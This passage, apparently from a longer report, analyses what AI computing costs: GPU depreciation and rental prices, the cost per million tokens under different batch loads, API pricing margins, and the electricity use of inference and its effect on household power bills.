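Cooper (2026) argues in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that Burry's charge of dishonesty doesn't follow from the evidence. Accounting rules define useful life as how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different replacement plans can properly choose different lives for the same server. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years also subtracts the expected resale price before depreciating them, which narrows the gap in annual depreciation. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have found that the chips last that long.

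Cooper adds that a company that assumes too long a life faces larger charges later. Suppose it buys $600 million of servers and depreciates them over six years, at $100 million a year. After three years, it decides they will last only four years in total. US rules don't require it to restate the earlier years, so the remaining $300 million all falls in year four. If it had assumed four years from the start, the charge would have been $150 million a year. It therefore reported $150 million too much profit over the first three years and $150 million too little in the fourth. Amazon similarly recorded about $920 million of extra charges in late 2024 for servers and network equipment it had decided to retire early. In its filing, quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon said it expected the same decision to cost about $0.6 billion more in 2025.

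This correction comes years later, and until then the reported cost of an hour of computing is too low. Cooper also faults the US rules for allowing a company to depreciate a whole installation over one useful life, even if some parts wear out or become obsolete sooner. International rules require a separate useful life for each significant part, as when an airline depreciates an aircraft's engines separately from its frame. He thinks the US rules may well make depreciation of AI infrastructure too low in the early years, even at companies that estimate honestly.

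Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, separates the question of whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years from the question of whether the investment earns more than it cost to fund. The two sides often treat these as one question. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment, and replacing chips quickly doesn't prove that the old ones have lost their value. He also distinguishes a chip's exit value, which is what a buyer would pay for it today, from its replacement value, which is what the same amount of computing would cost to buy now. When computing gets cheaper, a chip's replacement value falls even though the chip works as well as before.

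### What rental prices show

A chip that had lost its value would rent for little, so rental prices can test whether chips keep their value without relying on any company's accounts. The H100 is the best case to examine because it came out in September 2022 and now competes with three newer Nvidia chips, the H200, the B200 and the B300.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes a shortage of rental chips in early 2026 to demand from AI agents and image and video generation, together with rising memory prices. The H100's rental price rose 22% in a month, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn cited in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had predicted that once the next generation shipped in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away", meaning the H100 and H200. More recently, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour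 in actual transactions, though other measures differed, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Among newer chips, the B200's implied rental price rose while the B300's fell, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Date | H100 price per hour | Kind of price | Source |
| --- | ---: | --- | --- |
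| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rental on Ornn | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of actual transactions | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied price | EconoTimes |

These prices measure different things and don't form a single series, but every price from 2026 is well above the low of October 2025.

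By the method used for the GB300, an H100 bought at Patel and Nishball's mid-2025 price of about $31,000 and run at 80% utilisation costs about $1.52 an hour over six years and $2.29 over three. Patel and Nishball's own estimate is $1.42, before any profit for the owner. The October 2025 rent of $1.70 covered the six-year cost but not the three-year cost. A rent of $2.95 would repay the owner of a $31,000 chip even if it lasted only three years. Owners who bought earlier, when servers were more expensive, need a higher rent to break even.

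The rent is also about six times the roughly 50 cents an hour it costs to keep an H100 running. At least in the 2026 market, that rules out the critics' strongest claim, that a chip is worthless after three years. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before, with some renewals running through 2028. These longer renewals are better evidence than a month's rental price, because the customers have committed money to chips that will be about five years old by then. SemiAnalysis has an interest in this market, since it helps AI companies find chips to rent and sells pricing data to investors.

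Burry answers that pointing to fully booked chips "confuses physical utilization with value creation". He says airlines bring out old planes for the Thanksgiving rush even though those planes are barely profitable and worth very little. The comparison fits the H100 poorly, since its price of $2.95 an hour is far above its running costs. His argument is stronger when applied to the future. DSHR's Blog points out that older hardware makes money because buyers can't get enough of the newer kind, and that its value would vanish if supply caught up.

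The gap in rental price between the H100 and newer chips also appears to have widened. On Ornn in September, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, about half the B200's $6.75. In late November, EconoTimes reported $2.95 for the H100, less than a third of the B200's $9.52. Part of the change may come from differences in how the two sources calculate prices. If the change is real, the H100 is becoming obsolete relative to its successors while a general shortage holds up its price in dollars.

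The rental market so far supports a life of four years or more for the H100. There is much less evidence about the sixth year, which no H100 will reach before late 2027, or about chips bought in 2026 at $79,000, which must earn rent until 2032 to justify a six-year life. An estimate of today's hourly cost should probably use five years as its central case and also show the results for three and six. For the GB300 at 80% utilisation, the cost is $3.84 an hour over five years, $5.40 over three and $3.45 over six.

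### Owning or renting

An hour on a given chip has no single market price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists H100 rates from $1.49 an hour at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's cloud service, with Amazon at $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and prepay. Advertised prices can also change suddenly. SemiAnalysis explains that providers tend to hold them fixed for long periods and then move them when they run out of chips. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October 2026.

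Large customers rarely pay those rates. SemiAnalysis divides the market into short rentals of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and agreements of four or five years. AI companies dominate the longest agreements, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more. These agreements let the chip owner borrow cheaply, because the lender can see where the money will come from. The owner typically earns a return of 13% to 19% a year.

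To earn a 15% return over five years on the GB300 in the table, an owner would have to charge about $3.40 for every hour of the contract, including electricity. A B300, which uses the same generation of GPU in a different server, rented short-term for $10.85 an hour in late November, about three times as much. The short-term price includes a premium for scarcity and flexibility, and it covers the hours when the owner has no customer and the risk that next year's chip will push the rent down. A customer with a five-year contract takes on most of those risks. If that customer uses the chips only 80% of the time, each hour of use costs about $4.20.

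Buying makes sense if the chips will be busy enough. Someone who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used, while an owner pays the fixed costs all year, so owning is cheaper when

u > fixed cost per hour of the year / (rent − electricity)

An H100 with a six-year life has a fixed cost of about $1.12 per hour, whether or not it is in use. If renting costs $2.95 an hour, owning is cheaper than renting above 40% utilisation. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, the threshold was 71%. With a three-year life, the threshold would be 61% at $2.95, and at $1.70 owning would have cost more than renting even at full utilisation.

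Some comparisons with renting make owning a chip look cheaper than it is. Zhuang and colleagues estimate that an A800, an older Nvidia chip, costs its owner about 79 cents an hour, while cloud companies charge $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable capacity. The estimate covers the chip, its electricity and maintenance, and assumes the chip is busy all the time. It leaves out the server, the network, staff and financing, which the rental price has to cover.

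*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compares buying chips to run an openly available model with paying for a commercial model through its API. The time for the purchase to pay for itself ranged from 0.3 months, for a small model on a $2,000 graphics card, to 69 months, for a very large one on $240,000 of chips. In the longest case, nearly six years, the chips might be obsolete before they had paid for themselves. These figures assume that the chips run eight hours a day, 20 days a month. Running them around the clock would cut the 69 months to roughly 16, if the buyer had enough work to fill the time. Like Zhuang and colleagues, Pan and colleagues count the price of the chips and the electricity but no staff.

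An AI company that uses its own chips to work on a hard problem may give up rental income as well as sales. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers have begun to sublet part of their clusters. A company that rents GB300 chips for about $3.40 an hour on a five-year contract, and could sublet them at near the short-term price, gives up perhaps $10 for each hour a chip spends on a proof.

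## What does it cost to generate a million tokens?

A chip's hourly cost becomes a cost per token once you know how many tokens it produces in an hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

Suppose a GB300 costs $3.84 per hour of use, the five-year figure at 80% utilisation, and generates 1,000 tokens a second when busy. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1.07. At 100 tokens a second, they cost $10.67. The $3.84 already includes the cost of idle time, so the speed in the formula has to be the speed when busy. If the hourly cost is instead spread over every hour of the year, the speed has to be the average over the year.

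Estimates of a chip's hourly cost can differ by a factor of two or three, depending on which reasonable assumptions they use for its price and lifespan. The number of tokens generated per second can vary by a factor of more than 30 for the same model on the same chip, depending on how many people are using it.

### Serving many requests at once

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which the chip has to load from memory each time it writes a token. Loading them takes about as long for fifty requests as for one, so providers spread the loading time by running many requests through the chip together, which is called batching. *Beyond Benchmarks* timed 2,993 medical requests on two of Nvidia's A800 chips. The whole set took 2,034 seconds and cost 89 cents with eight requests at a time, compared with 774 seconds and 34 cents with 48 at a time.

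Many models also use only some of their parameters for any one token. R1, an open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. When the chip is serving large batches, the cost depends mostly on the number used per token.

A larger batch produces more tokens an hour, which lowers the cost per token, but each user's text arrives more slowly. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) estimate in *InferenceX v2* that DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's B200 chips costs about 56 cents per million output tokens when each user receives 50 tokens a second, and about $4 at 125 tokens a second. At 2.5 times the speed, each token therefore costs about seven times as much. Anthropic sold a fast mode of its Opus 4.6 model that was roughly 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price, and Patel and colleagues argue that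 the fast mode needed no special hardware.

The cost climbs steeply as a chip approaches its top speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives figures for a newer DeepSeek model on recorded sessions of coding agents. At 70 tokens a second per user, GB300 chips handled about 530 requests at once, and a million tokens cost just under one cent. At 151 tokens a second, they handled about one request at a time, and a million tokens cost 18 cents. These amounts are so small because they count every token, including input the chips had already processed, which made up most of the total. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports that none of the chips tested could run those sessions at 200 tokens a second.

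OpenAI charges half price for its Batch option in exchange for the customer agreeing to wait, which lets OpenAI run the work in large batches and at times of low demand.

### Why input is cheaper than output

The chip processes all of a request's input in parallel, then generates the output one token at a time. For every new token, it has to load the model's parameters again, along with the intermediate results stored for all the earlier text. An 8,000-token prompt can therefore take one pass through the model, while an 8,000-token answer takes up to 8,000 passes. Newer software reduces the number of passes by letting the model propose several tokens in each one. In one test by Patel and colleagues, this cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 from 25 cents to 6 cents per million tokens, counting input and output together.

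Output prices are usually five or six times input prices. Anthropic charges five times as much for output on its Opus models, and OpenAI six times as much on its Sol and Luna models, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). The gap in cost seems to be larger. Patel and colleagues estimate that Crusoe, a cloud company that sold access to DeepSeek R1, paid at most 23 cents per million input tokens and $2.96 per million output tokens, or 13 times as much for output. Crusoe charged $1.35 and $5.40, or four times as much. At those costs, it would have kept 83% of the price of input and 45% of the price of output.

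Caching makes input cheaper still. The provider keeps the intermediate results from an earlier request, so the chip doesn't have to process the same text again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the same 90% discount on cached input as GPT-6 Astra, according to *DuoCook* (2026). But Anthropic charges more than the ordinary input price to store the text. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026) gives Opus 5's rates as $6.25 per million tokens to keep text for five minutes and $10 to keep it for an hour, against $5 for ordinary input. One-hour storage saves money only from the third use. Sending a million tokens twice costs $10.50 with the cache and $10 without it, while sending them three times costs $11 with the cache and $15 without it.

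A cached token still costs the provider something, because it takes up memory and the chip reads it again for every token of output. Each output token therefore costs more to generate at the end of a long conversation than at the beginning.

### The same chip at low and high load

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how the cost per token changes with the number of requests a chip receives. The study used two H100 GPUs, rented from Microsoft's cloud at $6.98 an hour each, and three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. Patil ran each model in two versions, with its parameters stored in 16 or 8 bits, at seven rates from 1 to 200 requests a second. That made 42 runs of 500 measured requests each. Every request had 512 tokens of input and asked for 256 tokens of output. The requests arrived at random intervals, and their text was random so that caching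 couldn't affect the results.

These are the results for the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU:

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Multiple of the lowest cost | Typical wait for the first token |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | $7.60 | 24.4 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 5.0 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 2.5 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 1.18 | 0.11 seconds |
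| 50 | $0.32 | 1.02 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 1.00 | 2.6 seconds |
| 200 | $0.31 | 1.00 | 3.7 seconds |

At one request a second, the GPU generates about 255 tokens a second, or about 4% of the 6,238 it could generate with enough requests. The rent is $6.98 either way, so each token costs 24 times as much as it would at full capacity. An owner would see nearly the same effect, because electricity is a small part of a chip's hourly cost.

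Across the six setups, a token cost 17.5 to 36.3 times as much at one request a second as at full load. Patil's headline range, from 21 cents to $15.25 per million tokens, is wider because it compares different models. The low figure is for Qwen on one fully loaded GPU, and the high figure is for Mixtral on two nearly idle ones.

A company that serves people in real time can't reach the lowest cost, because at full load users wait several seconds for an answer to begin. Patil tested a limit that required 99% of requests to begin receiving an answer within 0.3 seconds and then take no more than 0.05 seconds per token. For Llama, the cheapest request rate that met the limit was 25 a second, which cost 18% more than the minimum. For the 16-bit version of Mixtral, the limit nearly doubled the cost.

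Further tests also found a cost gap between low and high load. With requests of varying length, the gap grew to 39 times for Llama and 48 times for Qwen. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, it shrank to between 7 and 11 times, partly because an A100 costs less to leave idle. When many requests shared the same opening text, caching cut the cost by 20% to 22% at 100 requests a second and made almost no difference at 10 or fewer.

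Patil concedes that an operator who watches costs would not keep a whole GPU for one request a second. The 24-fold penalty is a warning for a hospital or law firm considering buying its own chips. A company like OpenAI pools requests from millions of people, so it uses much more of its chips' capacity, although it still needs some spare for busy hours. If a large provider uses 35% to 80% of its capacity, idle time multiplies its cost per token by 2.9 at the low end and 1.25 at the high end.

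### Why estimates of serving cost disagree

Published estimates of serving cost range from far below list price to far above it. According to the software company Arize, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts serving cost near a quarter of list price. Arize doesn't explain how SemiAnalysis arrived at that figure, but it fits another of the firm's estimates. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) write that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the early months of 2026, which would put serving cost below 30% of revenue.

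*The Real Cost of an AI Token* finds that tokens from leading closed models, whose parameters are not public, sell for 11 to 23 times the hardware cost of generating them. A 2025 newsletter, *The Unsustainable Economics of LLM APIs*, finds that providers lose about 90% of the cost of every token. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) uses a simulation to estimate that the price is about ten times the cost.

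| | *The Unsustainable Economics of LLM APIs* | *The Real Cost of an AI Token* | CodeSOTA |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Active parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion | 55 to 370 billion |
| Hourly cost of one GPU | $5.30 | $1.92 | $2 to $9 |
| Output tokens per second | 385 | 400 | Scaled from DeepSeek's figures |
| Share of capacity in use | 60% | 100% | 35% to 80% |
| Cost per million output tokens | $6.37 | $1.33 | $1.17 to $4.73 |
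| Price used for comparison | $0.60 | $15 to $30 | $25 |
| Price divided by cost | 0.09 | 11 to 23 | 5 to 21 |

The newsletter and *The Real Cost of an AI Token* reach opposite conclusions, though they use almost the same model at almost the same speed. Their costs per million tokens differ by a factor of 4.8. Most of the gap comes from the hourly cost, because the newsletter used a discounted cloud rate for a newer chip and *The Real Cost of an AI Token* used the cost of owning an H100. The rest comes almost entirely from the share of capacity in use.

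The prices differ far more than the costs. The newsletter compared the cost of a 70-billion-parameter model with the 60-cent price of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small, cheap model at the time. *The Real Cost of an AI Token* used the prices of three flagship models, including $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, 42 times the newsletter's 60 cents. The newsletter's cost of $6.37 is about a quarter of that $25, so using the higher price would turn its 90% subsidy into a markup. The result would match SemiAnalysis' figure of a quarter of list price. The match is a coincidence, but the choice of price can determine whether a model appears to be sold at a loss or a profit.

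This makes the newsletter's comparison the weakest of them. One reader asked in the comments why it paired the mini model's price with the hardware for a large one. Another, apparently an OpenAI employee, called its maths "very wrong" but gave no figures.

*The Real Cost of an AI Token* has a milder form of the same problem. It gives Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 an identical cost of $1.33, so its markups differ only because the list prices do. It assumes that all three models have 70 billion parameters, which no company has said. It also assumes the chip is always busy. At 60% of capacity, its markups would fall to between 7 and 14.

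The figure of 400 tokens a second could be too low or too high. Better hardware would raise it. At the same speed per user, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts a million tokens at 59 cents on H100s and 8 cents on the newer GB200 chips. Software matters even more. In tests reported by Nishball and colleagues, software changes alone raised the output of one chip type, the B300, about 14-fold. But long inputs slow a chip down. In Patil's tests at 25 requests a second, requests with 4,096 tokens of input and 1,024 of output cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much per output token as the shorter ones.

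CodeSOTA handles the uncertainty more carefully by drawing the assumptions at random 100,000 times. The table gives the range for the middle 80% of the results, and the median is $2.41. The simulation starts from figures DeepSeek published in February 2025 for one day of serving its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 machines with eight GPUs each, which would cost $87,072 a day to rent at $2 per GPU-hour. The machines processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

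At R1's list prices, that day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, or 6.5 times the cost. Arize notes that DeepSeek's real revenue was lower because most of the use was free or discounted. The figures are still the best direct evidence on serving cost, because DeepSeek knew its model's size and counted its own machines. But they cover only DeepSeek's model, and CodeSOTA had to guess how much larger the closed American models are.

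All three estimates in the table also cover only output, which may be a small part of the bill. SemiAnalysis' coding agents read about 300 tokens for every one they write, and more than 90% of the input comes from cache. Nishball and colleagues estimate that such work costs an average of 99 cents per million tokens on Opus 4.7, whose list prices are $5 for input and $25 for output. Output accounts for about 8 of those 99 cents. A markup calculated on the $25 output price is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic earns from a coding agent, though it is a better guide for long reasoning, like the invented request earlier, where output made up over 70% of the bill.

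### Do API prices cover the serving cost?

Turning the formula around gives the speed below which a price no longer covers the hardware:

break-even tokens per second = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (price per million tokens × 3,600)

At $3.84 an hour, a GB300 has to generate about 21 tokens a second across all its users to cover its cost at Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens, or about 43 at Opus 5's price of $25. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 output tokens a second from each eight-GPU machine, or 1,850 per GPU, on chips older than the GB300. A closed model would have to be very large, or serve very few users at a time, to use 40 or more times as much chip time per token as DeepSeek's.

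List prices for the leading closed models almost certainly cover the cost of serving a paying customer, probably several times over. Even the high end of CodeSOTA's range, $4.73, is less than half of Opus 5's price after a 50% batch discount.

Whether prices cover costs is less clear for cheap open models, which many companies compete to sell. Patel and colleagues ignore idle time in their estimate for Crusoe, but if Crusoe used less than 55% of its capacity, its output price would no longer cover the cost, although its income from input might make up the difference. *The Real Cost of an AI Token* puts DeepSeek V4 Flash's price at only 1.3 times its hardware cost, and PitchBook argues that the lowest prices on the market are already below serving cost.

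The prices of these cheap models can show the margins on expensive ones only if both need similar amounts of computing, and nobody outside the closed companies knows whether they do. Some analysts reason that if a company can profitably sell a good open model at $4.40 per million output tokens, the $25 or $30 charged for a closed model must be nearly all profit. But the higher price may reflect a larger model as well as a larger margin.

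CodeSOTA's estimated cost rises in proportion to the number of active parameters, but the calculation only goes up to 370 billion. With a trillion active parameters and typical values for everything else, the cost would be about $13 per million output tokens, so a $25 price would be about twice the cost instead of ten times. At just under two trillion, the price would no longer cover the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither the size of their models nor the speed of their chips. Anthropic's share-offering documents can't be used to work out the cost either, because, as Sacra points out, the computing expense in them includes more than serving customers.

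## How much electricity does a result use, and who pays for it?

Electricity accounts for about 18 cents of the $2.80 it costs to own and run a GB300 GPU for an hour. It matters more than its share of the cost because people with no connection to the AI company, such as households on the same grid, may help pay to supply it. Estimating how much they pay starts with how much electricity a result uses.

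### From watts to tokens

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand of those. Researchers who measure chips often use joules instead. There are 3,600 joules in a watt-hour, so one joule per token is 0.278 kWh per million tokens. The energy per token depends on how much power the machine draws and how fast it generates text:

kWh per million tokens = power in kW × PUE × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

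Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The rest goes mostly to cooling and losses in power delivery. *Position* (2026) puts the industry average at about 1.56 and the best sites at 1.08 to 1.09.

A GB300 draws about 1.9 kW, including its share of the rack's power. With 14% added for overhead, it uses 0.6 kWh per million tokens at 1,000 tokens a second and 6 kWh at 100 tokens a second. *Token Arena* (2026) applies a similar formula to models available only through an API, using the chip's rated power and choosing the higher figure when in doubt.

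Two requests with the same number of tokens can use different amounts of energy. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) split a request's energy into a fixed part, for reading the prompt and starting up, and a part that grows with each token of output. They ran a small Llama model on 16 requests at once, each with about 4,000 tokens of input. Raising the output from 10 to 512 tokens per request increased the batch's total energy fivefold, from 1,190 to 5,930 joules, but cut the energy per output token by 90%, from 7.46 to 0.72 joules.

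### What the published figures count

The best-known figure from a provider is Google's. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, the processors and memory of their host machines 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads 0.02 Wh. Many earlier studies counted only the active chips and assumed they were busier than they are in practice. That method would have given 0.10 Wh.

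Google measured its own machines in normal use, which no outsider can do. But it didn't publish the length of the median prompt or answer, so nobody can convert its figure of 0.24 Wh into energy per token. To find the median, Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and took the average for the model that handled the middle prompt in that ranking. The figure therefore doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. It also excludes training and the network outside Google's data centres.

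Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in 2025, without explaining what it covered.

Outsiders can check energy use on open models. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) simulated large open models on servers with eight or ten H100 chips. They ran the simulation 10,000 times, each time with randomly drawn values for power, overhead and answer length. The median was 0.31 Wh for ordinary queries, which typically had 300-token answers, and 3.91 Wh for long ones, which typically had 5,000-token answers. All the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, but their result for ordinary queries agrees with Google's measurement. They argue that some widely quoted estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they come from tests that ran one request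 at a time.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, directly measured the energy use of 46 AI models on H100 and B200 chips. One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, can answer with or without extended reasoning. It used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary chat and 0.312 on hard problems with reasoning switched on. The reasoning answers were also 11 times as long, so each used 23 times as much energy. Long answers take up more of the chip's memory, which limited the chip to 128 requests at once instead of 512.

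In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, on an H100 with only eight requests at a time. The model used about 25 times as much energy per token as Qwen did in chat. Batch size probably also explains much of this difference.

| Estimate | What it counts | Wh per answer | kWh per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Elsworth and colleagues, median Gemini prompt | Whole data centre | 0.24 | Unknown |
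| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary query | Server and overheads | 0.31 | About 1.0 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long query | Server and overheads | 3.91 | About 0.8 |
| Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B, chat | GPU only | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Chung and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | GPU only | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Krupp and colleagues, Mistral 7B | GPU only | | 1.07 |

The GPU-only figures need adjusting before comparison with the others. Chung and colleagues put GPUs at 50% to 70% of a data centre's power, so total electricity use is about 1.4 to 2 times what they measured.

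None of these measurements covers the leading closed models. According to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how the energy use of its models compares. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates energy use by matching each closed model to open models that perform similarly on known hardware. It estimates that large models such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol use nearly four times as much energy on average as the companies' smaller ones. The ratio is plausible, but it depends on the guess that models with similar performance run on similar hardware in similar ways.

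### Long agent runs

The electricity used by a median chat prompt is a poor guide to the electricity behind a hard result. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated his own electricity use over eight weeks in the summer of 2026. He typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which made more than 14,000 calls to the model and processed 3.2 billion tokens. At Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, he would have used about 0.3 kWh. His own estimate is 170 kWh, about 600 times as much.

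The estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, because Anthropic doesn't publish its energy use. About 96% of the tokens were cached input that the agent read again at every step, and only 0.4% were output. Hausfather assumed that a cached token uses 10% as much energy as a fresh one, the same as the ratio of their prices, and then tried 1% and 25%. Those and two other methods gave a range of 70 to 330 kWh.

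Multiplying all the tokens by the energy of an output token would be as misleading as counting prompts. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated 0.54 to 1.95 kWh per million output tokens, depending on how much text is in the model's context. At the top rate, Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens would use over 6,000 kWh, about 37 times his estimate. His estimate averages about 0.05 kWh per million tokens of all kinds. Readers therefore can't estimate the electricity behind a result that took "billions of tokens" without knowing how many were output.

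Couch's figures are rough, as he says. He started from Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and divided the energy between input and output in the same proportion as Anthropic's prices. He got 41 Wh for his median coding session, which had 24 requests, and about 1,300 Wh for a typical working day.

The Microsoft study is also a poor guide to the energy use of long runs. Oviedo and colleagues assume that a server's speed stays level during very long answers, although it usually falls, and they leave out the energy used to run tools. They expect requests with around 100,000 tokens of input to use substantially more energy, though caching reduces the difference.

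### What the electricity costs

American industrial customers pay about 7 to 8 cents per kWh (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, *Photons = Tokens*, 2026). The table below multiplies four estimates of energy use by 8 cents per kWh and compares the results with the list prices of GPT-6 Astra ($50 per million output tokens) and Claude Opus 5 ($25).

| Basis | kWh per million output tokens | Electricity | Share of Astra's price | Share of Opus 5's price |
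| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GB300 at 1,000 tokens a second | 0.6 | 4.8 cents | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long query | 0.8 | 6.4 cents | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Couch, longest inputs | 1.95 | 15.6 cents | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| GB300 at 100 tokens a second | 6.0 | 48 cents | 1.0% | 1.9% |

In every row, electricity is less than 2% of the price. It's a larger share of the serving cost, but still under 5% on a GB300 that generates 1,000 tokens a second. Serving a million tokens on that GPU costs $1.07, and if the price of power doubled, that would rise by about 5 cents.

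The results from the agents' logs are similar. Couch's typical day used about 10 cents of electricity, or 0.5% to 0.7% of the $15 to $20 its tokens cost at API prices. Hausfather's eight weeks used about $14 of electricity. His tokens would have cost roughly $2,600 at Opus 5's list prices, assuming that all tokens other than output and cache reads were new text stored for five minutes. His upper estimate of 330 kWh would cost $26, or 1% of the token cost.

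Electricity can limit an AI company even though it's cheap. *Position* argues that in some regions the supply of power, not chips, now limits how many tokens a data centre can produce. In the first row of the table, a kilowatt-hour that costs 8 cents produces about 1.7 million tokens, which would sell for about $83 at Astra's list price. A company with chips waiting for power would therefore pay far more than the industrial rate to get power sooner. This helps explain why some data centres plan to build their own gas generators, and it means higher electricity prices alone would do little to slow demand.

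### Power plants, lines and other people's bills

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (billion kWh) of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that this would reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

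Growth on that scale requires new power plants and lines, and utilities usually spread the expense over all their customers. Litowitz and colleagues also argue that industrial electricity prices are already below the full cost to society, so households and the environment subsidise AI companies. They put the American AI industry's power bill for 2028 at about $23 billion, using the highest projection of its demand, but they don't estimate the subsidy.

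The clearest figures come from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Besides paying for electricity, PJM's customers pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets the price of this capacity in an auction, and utilities pass it on in their bills. Capacity for the year from June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the auction without existing and forecast data centres and attributed $9.3 billion of the total to them.

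Data centres raised bills by $9.3 billion, which is probably much more than the value of the resources they used up. The auction pays nearly every plant the same price, so when demand pushes the price up, owners of plants that were already running also earn more. Much of the $9.3 billion is therefore a transfer from electricity customers to plant owners. That transfer is a real loss to a household in Ohio, but not all of the $9.3 billion should count towards the social cost of AI. The figure also covers all data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

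Data-centre companies reply that large customers can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Whether large customers do so depends on how much new equipment they need. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year of fixed costs and sells 20 billion kWh, so each kWh covers 5 cents of fixed costs. A data centre then adds 4 billion kWh a year, a steady load of about 460 megawatts.

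| New fixed costs per year | Total fixed costs | Fixed cost per kWh | Effect on other customers |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| $100 million | $1.1 billion | 4.6 cents | They pay $83 million less |
| $200 million | $1.2 billion | 5.0 cents | None |
| $400 million | $1.4 billion | 5.8 cents | They pay $167 million more |

Other customers gain if the new equipment costs less per added kWh than the existing grid does. This has happened in some places but not in others. It is most likely where the grid has spare capacity, and least likely where the utility has to build new plants and long lines at today's prices.

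Virginia has more data centres than any other state. The state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found in 2024 that data centres were covering their share of costs under existing rates, but estimated that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation.

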